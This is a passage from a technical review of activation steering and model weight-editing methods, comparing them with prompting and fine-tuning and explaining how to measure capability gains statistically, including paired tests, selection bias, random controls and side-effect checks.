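| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |
| Instruction plus steering in one layer | 89.8% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 93.1% |

Steering alone did about as well as the prompt on three models and much worse on Gemma-2-9B. Part of the problem is that five of the 12 types need a detail such as a number. A vector for dividing a response into sections can't specify whether the user wants two or three. Without those five types, steering every layer beat prompting on three of the four models.

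In the last row, adding steering to the prompt raised accuracy by 7 to 24 points and lowered coherence by up to six points. This looks like elicitation, since the models could evidently follow more of these instructions than they did with the prompt alone. But the prompt only stated the instruction, while the steering was derived from successful examples, so a few worked examples in the prompt might have produced some of the same gain.

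### Which activations make a good vector

A prompt-based vector comes from what the model computes before it responds, while many of the reasoning vectors described earlier came from finished solutions. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters on Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their targets included mentioning coffee and writing with many emoji. For emoji, one source text was an instruction to use emoji followed by a question, and another was an answer full of emoji.

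They counted a response as a success if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable. These are averages over the three models:

| Source text | Activations at the last token | Average over all tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Each figure comes from the best layers and strength that Ye and colleagues found, so all are probably somewhat too high. But they ran the same search for every source, and the gap between 47.6% and 19.8% is large.

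They argue that the last token of the prompt captures the model when it is about to produce the behaviour, whereas an answer's activations mostly record what the model has already written. They got even better vectors from texts that stop just before the target word. For the concept "dog", one such text ends with "Before bed, I like to settle down with my". Subtracting the activations of a matching text without the target removes what the two texts share, such as the chat format.

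None of these targets is a reasoning skill, so it is unclear whether the same change would improve vectors for mathematics. Kayan and Zhang did compute their fairly successful vector from prompts.

Steering fewer entries of the activations may also help. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LLaMA2-7B-Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model scored 70.5%. Steering the whole output of one attention head raised the score to 71.6% or 73.7%, depending on the method, while steering just one of the head's 128 entries raised it to 74.5%. Steering other entries lowered the score, which suggests that steering the whole head mixes helpful changes with harmful ones.

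However, that entry was the best of about 32 they tried. In their example, changing it makes "yes" more likely on a question where "yes" is correct. Like the push towards "valid" or "invalid" in Valentino and colleagues' experiments, this may correct a bias towards one answer without improving how the model processes the question.

### The same method on 36 models

A method that works on two or three models may fail on others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The three methods did not include mean-difference vectors.

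The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an early layer and the last one. For the capital of Australia, for example, the early layer might give "Sydney" 20% and "Canberra" 5%, and the last layer might give them 40% and 30%. DoLa picks "Canberra" because its probability grew sixfold, while that of "Sydney" only doubled. DoLa changes only the final choice of token and adds no vector to the activations.

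DoLa's inventors tested it on the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues found that it does work there, raising the 7B model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 26% to 32%. Of the nine other models they tried, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse, even with the best settings for each. Qwen 2 72B dropped from 44% to 39%. In the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to jump at the same layer, so comparing them with earlier layers reveals little about which answer is right.

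The other two methods use the in-context vectors of Todd and colleagues and of Hendel and colleagues, which are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. Da Silva and colleagues tested them on 11 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. They compared each vector with five worked examples given to the same model. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the accuracy from those examples:

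| | Half | 90% | All of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Todd and colleagues' vectors, original settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Todd and colleagues' vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Hendel and colleagues' vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Five examples in the prompt did better than the best-tuned vector in 72% of cases. The vectors had an advantage in this comparison, because Da Silva and colleagues reported the vectors' best result from many combinations of settings.

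They also found that a few attention heads aren't always enough to carry a task. When Mistral-7B named capitals, the vector had no useful effect until it combined the outputs of 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. They compared the models' number of layers, vocabulary size and other architectural features, but found no pattern that predicted which models would respond. Hendel and colleagues' vectors did work reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion weights.

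### Inputs that a vector steers backwards

The mean-difference method has a similar problem within a single model. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 40 sets of questions, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Most sets concern a trait or opinion, and each question offers two answers, one of which shows the trait.

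For each question, they varied α from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the model's score for the answer that matches the trait minus its score for the other answer. They fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope the "steerability". If the difference rises from −3 to 3 over that range, the slope is 2. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait it was meant to promote.

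Every set contained some questions with negative slopes, and in several sets they made up almost half. A positive average can hide these questions. For example, if steering raises the difference by 3 on 60 questions and lowers it by 2 on the other 40, the average change is still an increase of 1.

Part of the variation came from the layout of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced the training data so that the answer showing the trait was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No" where those were the options. Some vectors still worked much better when that answer was B, and others when it was A. Balancing removes a constant preference for one letter from the vector, but it doesn't make the model equally easy to steer towards both letters.

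Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked when Tan and colleagues added new instructions, though less well on average, particularly in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models they tested, and concluded that steerability depends mostly on the data. Da Silva and colleagues found large differences between models. The two findings are compatible because Tan and colleagues compared only two models, both tuned for chat, and used a different steering method.

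When steering pushes a model in the opposite direction from the one intended, it affects a capability score only if it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Such reversals are a good reason to count the answers that steering makes wrong as well as those it corrects. They also help explain why methods that choose a direction for each problem, such as K-CAST, can succeed where one fixed vector does not.

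### One direction with four effects

Many researchers expect steering to work because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that each concept in a model corresponds to a direction in its activations. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tests two claims that often accompany the hypothesis. The first is that pushing activations further along a direction gives more of its concept. The second is that adding two directions combines their concepts, so that a vector for "feedback" plus a vector for "informal style" would represent informal feedback.

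Hewitt found counterexamples to both by training vectors with gradient descent. In the first experiment, he trained one direction v together with four strengths. At each strength, the vector steers the model for a different task and not for the other three. One task is writing responses with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, he trained two vectors, each steering for a different task. Their sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

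Results like these are possible because the layers after the steering point are not linear. A made-up example shows how. Suppose that, when steering pushes the stream by α along v, two later neurons take the values

n₁ = max(0, α − 1) and n₂ = max(0, α − 3)

and that the model writes gloomily when n₁ − 3n₂ is positive and in French when n₂ is positive. At α = 2, n₁ is 1 and n₂ is 0, so the response is gloomy. At α = 5, n₁ is 4 and n₂ is 2, so the response is in French and no longer gloomy. Nothing about v itself means "gloomy" or "French". The effect depends on which thresholds the push crosses.

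One can object that these vectors were trained to produce strange behaviour, and that vectors computed from ordinary texts might still be well behaved. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is no more natural than a trained vector, and that trained vectors steer better anyway. He also accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts. His experiments are best read as proof that exceptions exist in ordinary language models, but they don't show how common the exceptions are among vectors that people use.

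Two other results suggest that a steering vector that works may not represent the intended concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT into sparse autoencoder features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, though the autoencoder's labels may be partly responsible, as Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that many different vectors can produce indistinguishable behaviour, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which of them, if any, is the concept's direction.

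Steering doesn't need the hypothesis to be true. Let S(h) be the model's score for a desired token. For a small push,

S(h + αv) ≈ S(h) + α(g·v)

where g is the gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each entry of h. Any vector with a positive g·v raises the score. If g is (2, 1, 0), then (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) each raise it by 2α, although they are at right angles. Adding 5 to the third entry of either makes no difference at all. Steering therefore works as long as v has a positive g·v on most of the relevant inputs, whether or not v stands for anything. This also fits the several perpendicular vectors that improved reasoning in Sinii and colleagues' experiments.

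The value of g changes from one text to the next, and where g·v is negative, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect, as it did for many of Tan and colleagues' questions. The formula is also an approximation that holds only for small α. When α is large enough, the effect can change completely, as it did in Hewitt's first experiment, so someone who doubles α or adds two vectors has to test the result as if it were a new vector.

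### Choosing between the methods

Prompting is the best first choice for most purposes. A prompt works through an ordinary chat interface, can specify details such as "three sections", and takes seconds to change. Without any training examples, prompting beat both fine-tuning and the simpler forms of steering on AxBench, and five worked examples in a prompt usually beat an in-context vector. The method that overtook prompting on AxBench normally needs a working prompt to learn from.

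The case for steering over prompting is stronger when the same instruction would be used many times. A 500-token instruction takes up 500 tokens of the context window in every conversation, while a vector takes up none. Vectors also need little storage. One vector for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each, so a thousand of them fit in about 8 megabytes. A thousand fully tuned copies of the model would need 16 terabytes. Methods that change the activations in slightly more elaborate ways are also compact. Adila and Cooper (2025), in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, write that one of them, ReFT, can match LoRA with 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters.

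A steering strength is also easier to adjust finely than an instruction. A developer can set α to 0.7 instead of 0.8, or apply the vector only to certain tokens or only when a classifier expects the model to fail. Given Hewitt's result, this advantage holds only within the range of strengths the developer has tested. Steering may also reduce the model's general ability. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* reports that steering vectors tend to make models worse overall, often significantly, and that many studies don't check for this or underestimate it.

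The IFEval results support combining steering with a prompt when the prompt helps but isn't reliable enough alone. For mathematics, a trained steering vector can replace full fine-tuning on some models, though training the vector still takes a lot of compute.

Fine-tuning is better when the model needs to learn something that a fixed change to its activations can't supply, such as new facts or a method that varies from problem to problem. It also suits cases where there are plenty of good examples and the change should apply to every request. With as few as 72 examples, as on AxBench, fine-tuning may do no better than a prompt.

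## How to measure a change in capability

Suppose a developer steers or edits a model, and its score on MATH-500 rises by four points. The intervention may be responsible, but so may luck or some small difference between the two tests. To tell these apart, the developer can take the following steps:

1. Fix the prompt, sampling settings, token budget and grading program.
2. Choose the layer, strength and components on development problems.
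3. Test the chosen version on problems that played no part in the choice, and don't go back to adjust it.
4. Repeat the test with several seeds. (A seed is the number that starts the software's random draws, so a new seed gives new answers from the same model.)
5. Run the same test on random controls.
6. Run it on the unmodified model with a carefully chosen prompt, and again with different decoding settings.
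7. Run it on a small fine-tune that costs about as much as the intervention.
8. Test other tasks, to find side effects and to see how far the gain extends.

### How much the test conditions matter

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a score can change when the model stays the same. They tested open reasoning models with about 1.5 or 7 billion weights, varying one condition at a time:

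| Condition varied | Largest change in score |
| --- | --- |
| Seed | 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

Top-p limits each draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. The seed mattered most on AIME 2024, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. The difference in the last row may be partly luck, because it comes from one model over three seeds. The only other model tested with both software packages scored the same with both.

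Software packages differ in their prompts and in how they find the answer in a response. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend a grading program that recognises equivalent answers, such as ½ and 0.5, so that a change of format can't raise the score.

A faulty grader doesn't always distort the gain, though. The official IFEval program has a bug that makes it count a random letter when an instruction concerns how often a punctuation mark appears. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) graded the same Qwen3.5-9B responses with the original program and a corrected version. Fixing the bug raised the scores before and after a weight edit by about 0.6 points each, so the gain from the edit stayed at 1.7 points.

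Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested published models under uniform conditions, using ten seeds for the smallest tests. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning for three models. In the retest, these models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for their starting model. DeepScaleR's gain held up better. The model scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, and on AIME 2025 it scored 30.3%, compared with 22.3% for the same starting model.

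Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping them the same across tasks. Tuning each model separately matters for weight edits because some of them act like a change of temperature. If both models share settings that suit the unmodified model badly, as happened with Qwen3.5-0.8B, the edit is credited with fixing a problem that better settings would also have fixed.

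### How much of a gain can be luck

Any test uses only a small sample of the problems it could have used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to allow for this. If a model gets a share p of n problems right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 problems and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 500), or about 2.2 points. The model's true accuracy will be within two standard errors of the score, or about 4.4 points, around 95% of the time. With 30 problems, the standard error is about 9 points.

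The difference between two separate scores is less certain than either score. Its standard error is 2.2 × √2, or about 3.2 points, so a gain of 4 points is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be luck. But if both versions of the model answer the same problems, a paired test can ignore the problems where they get the same result. Suppose an edit fixes 60 problems and breaks 40. The gain is 20 out of 500, or 4 points. If the edit made no real difference, each of those 100 problems would have been equally likely to go either way, so

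z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2

Chance alone produces a z at least this far from zero about 5% of the time, so this is borderline evidence. An edit that fixed 25 problems and broke 5 would also gain 4 points, but its z would be about 3.7. Researchers should report both the number of problems fixed and the number broken. When Syed tested his 139,750-weight edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B in reasoning mode, it fixed 605 GSM8K problems and broke 44. On HumanEval it fixed 14 and broke 20, a difference that chance could easily produce.

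Before running a test, researchers can estimate the smallest gain it is likely to detect. Using Miller's approach, the smallest gain that a paired test would detect four times out of five is about

2.8 × √((D + R/K) / n)

Here K is the number of answers each version gives to each problem, D measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from problem to problem, and R measures the randomness in their answers. Miller's worked example assumes that problems range evenly from impossible to trivial and that the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5, which makes D 1/12 and R 1/3. (The paper gives D as 1/9, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) With 500 problems, the smallest gain the test can detect is then about 8 points with one answer per problem, 5 points with four, and 3.6 points with unlimited answers. An edited model usually resembles its original more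 than the two models in this example resemble each other, which makes smaller gains detectable. Still, many reported gains on MATH-500 are close to the smallest the test can detect.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness in a model's answers. Suppose a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. The average is still 50%, but the result now depends much more on which questions are in the test. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the randomness without causing this problem.

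The formulas above assume that problems are independent. Four answers to the same problem are not independent, so researchers should average their scores before calculating the standard error. Related problems need a similar adjustment. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error.

The same issue arises with Prakash and colleagues, who tested their component training on 2,000 problems built from 100 templates. If the model solves either all or none of the problems from each template, the test is only as informative as one with 100 independent problems. At 50% accuracy, the standard error would then be 5 points, compared with 1.1 points for 2,000 independent problems. The actual standard error is probably somewhere in between.

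### Choosing the best of many settings

Trying five layers with six strengths each gives 30 settings. Suppose none of them changes the model's true accuracy of 50%, and a researcher tests each one on 500 problems. The best of 30 independent scores will on average be about two standard errors too high, which looks like a gain of about 4.5 points. In practice the settings are tested on the same problems, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the false gain falls to about 3.2 points. Choosing the setting on separate development problems avoids this error, because luck in the choice doesn't carry over to the test problems.

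An edit's gain can shrink on problems that weren't used to choose it. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B for seven kinds of task. In one search, a candidate edit for medical questions raised the smaller model's score from 21 to 32 out of 64, a gain of 17 percentage points. On fresh questions, the score rose from 48 to 56 out of 128, a gain of 6 percentage points. The researchers had instructed Astra to keep an edit only if its gain on problems it hadn't used to choose the edit was clearly larger than the standard error. Astra kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches, including this one.

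Development problems also have to resemble the final test. One edit of the 9B model raised its score on a batch of development mathematics problems from 54.7% to 84.4%, but lowered its MATH-500 score from 97.7% to 97.4%. The unedited model's scores show that the two tests were very different and that MATH-500 left almost no room for improvement.

*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3.5-0.8B propose edits to its own weights. In the first version, a program kept any edit that let the model solve at least one more of 64 practice problems without doing worse on either half of them. This requirement is very weak, and accuracy on separate validation problems fell in over 40% of the rounds where the program kept an edit.

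They later used 256 practice problems and required a gain of at least three. Of 24 runs, the one with the best validation result raised GSM8K accuracy from 11.8% to 61.0%, a gain of 49 points. Ling and colleagues had also picked six runs in advance, and these gained an average of 24.7 points. That average is a better guide to what the method usually achieves, because the larger gain reflects luck and selection. Hu and colleagues ran their search for a mathematics edit of the 0.8B model three times, and the resulting edits raised its MATH-500 score by 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points.

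Leaving out failed runs has the same effect as picking the best ones. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), frontier models edited weaker ones to do tasks that a prompt would normally teach with examples. The finished runs matched fine-tuning, but one editing model's results fell below fine-tuning when unfinished runs were included.

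When an AI agent does the editing, the safest approach is to deny it access to the final test. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents edit small open models to improve skills such as writing database queries. The benchmark scores the edited models on prompts that the agents never see.

### Giving the controls an equal chance

A random control should match the intervention in size and location. Hu and colleagues compared one of their mathematics edits with several alternatives on 48 problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The model solved 6 problems unedited, 20 with the edit, none with the edit's direction reversed, and 10 with a random direction of the same length. The chosen direction clearly matters, but one random direction is little evidence of how random directions usually perform.

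Ling and colleagues tried 352 random edits of Qwen3.5-0.8B. They first measured how much the unedited model's score on 128 questions varied from seed to seed, and used the middle 90% of those scores as a baseline range. On GSM8K questions, 24 edits scored above the range and 78 below it. Chance alone would put about 18 above, so this count is weak evidence that any edit helped. But at least one did. Ling and colleagues retested the best eight on 512 more questions, and the winner then scored 22.3% on the full GSM8K test, compared with about 12% for the unedited model.

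If a search produced the intervention, a search should produce the random control too. Ling and colleagues reran their first version with random proposals in place of the model's, allowing the same number of tries. The best result on GSM8K was 32.8% for random proposals and 31.9% for the model's. On MATH-500, the model's proposals reached 17.3%, while none of the random ones improved the score. On GSM8K, comparing the model's best edit with a single random one would have made the model's proposals look far better than they were.

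Researchers should put as much effort into tuning prompts and decoding settings as into tuning the intervention. Someone who tries 30 steering strengths could try a similar number of prompts and decoding settings on the same development problems. The small fine-tune should get the same examples as the intervention and as much computing time, including search time. It often performs about as well as the intervention. Syed's rank-16 LoRA scored 41.0% on MATH-500 with a 4,096-token budget, compared with 42.9% for his 1,398-weight edit.

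### Testing for side effects

Side effects are easiest to find on tasks that the intervention is likely to disturb. For example, an edit that makes a model stop reasoning sooner should be tested on problems that take a lot of reasoning. One test isn't enough, however. Syed's larger edit raised the number of finished responses on GSM8K from 18 to 1,244 out of 1,319, but lowered it on HumanEval from 61 to 36 out of 164. An edit that reduces looping in mathematics may therefore increase it in programming.

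An edit can do harm even when the measured drop in score isn't statistically significant. Suppose an edit lowers a model's MMLU score by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.5. The true loss could be as large as 4 points. Researchers should report the largest loss consistent with the result, rather than "no significant change".

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage because the model only has to rank one option above the others. After an edit, it could still pick the right letter but repeat itself when it writes freely. Similarly, factual edits that pass the usual tests often fail when the model writes its own answer. A check for side effects therefore needs both multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

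Perplexity on ordinary text is a quick check of fluency, but it measures how well the model predicts text written by people. A model could do well on it and still repeat itself when it generates text, so someone also has to read a sample of its responses or have another model grade them.

Researchers should also report the length of responses and how many were cut off at the token budget. Fewer cut-off responses don't always mean more correct ones. Another candidate edit from the medical search reduced the number of cut-off responses from 502 to 296 out of 3,072, but correct answers also fell, from 1,376 to 1,356. Length also affects cost. An edit of the 9B model raised its score on IFEval development problems from 91.4% to 93.1% while cutting total tokens by 30%. Many users would value the lower cost more than the extra accuracy.

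### Testing how far the gain extends

A narrow gain may disappear when only the wording of a problem changes. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* found that edits worked across different wordings only when the editing model had information that those wordings would be in the test. Researchers should therefore hold out some wordings and some types of problem for testing.

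Transfer to new types of problem is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues' mathematics edit raised the 0.8B model's score on SciBench, a set of college science problems, from 1.4% to 21.5%. An edit made specifically for SciBench reached only 18.5%. The mathematics edit also added 12 points on IFEval. Obstacle removal would produce this kind of broad transfer, because ending the model's loops raises its score wherever they occur. The gains therefore may not reflect a broad increase in ability.

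Other languages are a useful test when the skill shouldn't depend on the language. Maraia and colleagues trained their steering method for judging logical arguments only on English, then tested it on machine translations into nine other languages. Six of these are common in training data, such as French and Chinese. The other three, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, are much rarer. The table averages bias-penalised accuracy over the three models for which there are complete results:

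| | English | Six common languages | Three rarer languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 44.3% | 38.9% | 49.9% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 62.0% | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| Steering | 96.5% | 83.5% | 63.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.2% | 85.4% | 66.9% |

The gain from steering carries over well to the common languages but shrinks from 52 points in English to 14 in the rarer ones. In both groups of other languages, fine-tuning does slightly better. The paper's own averages show steering slightly ahead instead, because they compare steering on six models with fine-tuning on three. (The fine-tuning and prompting results also come from only one of three ways of splitting the data.)

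Longer tasks can show that a model still can't use a skill on its own. SciCode consists of scientific programming problems in which each step builds on the code from earlier steps. During development, Hu and colleagues supplied correct code for the earlier steps, and the 0.8B model's best score rose from 11% to 50%. In the final test, the model had to use its own code and get every step right. It completed none of the 65 problems, before or after the edit.

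### The evidence each claim needs

A higher score can support several different claims, and some of them need much more evidence than others:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score is higher | A gain on held-out problems that is large compared with its standard error and holds across seeds | The gain disappears with new problems, new seeds or a better grading program |
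| An obstacle is gone | The fault is rarer, the extra correct answers come from responses it used to spoil, and other ways of ending it also help | The fault is rarer, but the model gets no more answers right |
| The intervention elicited a latent capability | The unmodified model can solve the same problems with a better prompt, other decoding settings or repeated attempts | The unmodified model never solves them, even with many attempts and enough tokens |
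| The model has a new capability | It regularly solves problems that the original fails under all those conditions, including problems unlike the training examples | More attempts by the original solve just as many of them |
| The researchers understand the mechanism | Their explanation correctly predicts what happens when they reverse, remove, move or replace the change | The predictions fail, or changes that don't fit the explanation work just as well |

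For the third and fourth claims, researchers have to compare the two versions problem by problem, not just by an average such as pass@k.

The last claim is largely separate from the others, because an edit can work even when the explanation for it is wrong. Qwen3.5-0.8B wrote that the edit that took its GSM8K score to 61.0% would undo a mistaken multiplication of some of its weights by about −1.98. But the edit multiplied the weights by that number, and undoing the mistake would have required dividing by it. Another of its explanations was just "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from a practice answer.

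Syed tested his explanation by replacing his four-column edit with three fixed vectors, one in each of the model's first three layers. The model with the vectors reached similar accuracy, and its most probable next token matched the edited model's 98.1% of the time on sample reasoning texts, compared with 93.2% for the unedited model. But when he put all three vectors into the first layer, accuracy on MATH-500 was about 21%, less than half that of the four-column edit. His explanation covers what the edit adds to each layer, but not why the additions have to be spread across three layers.
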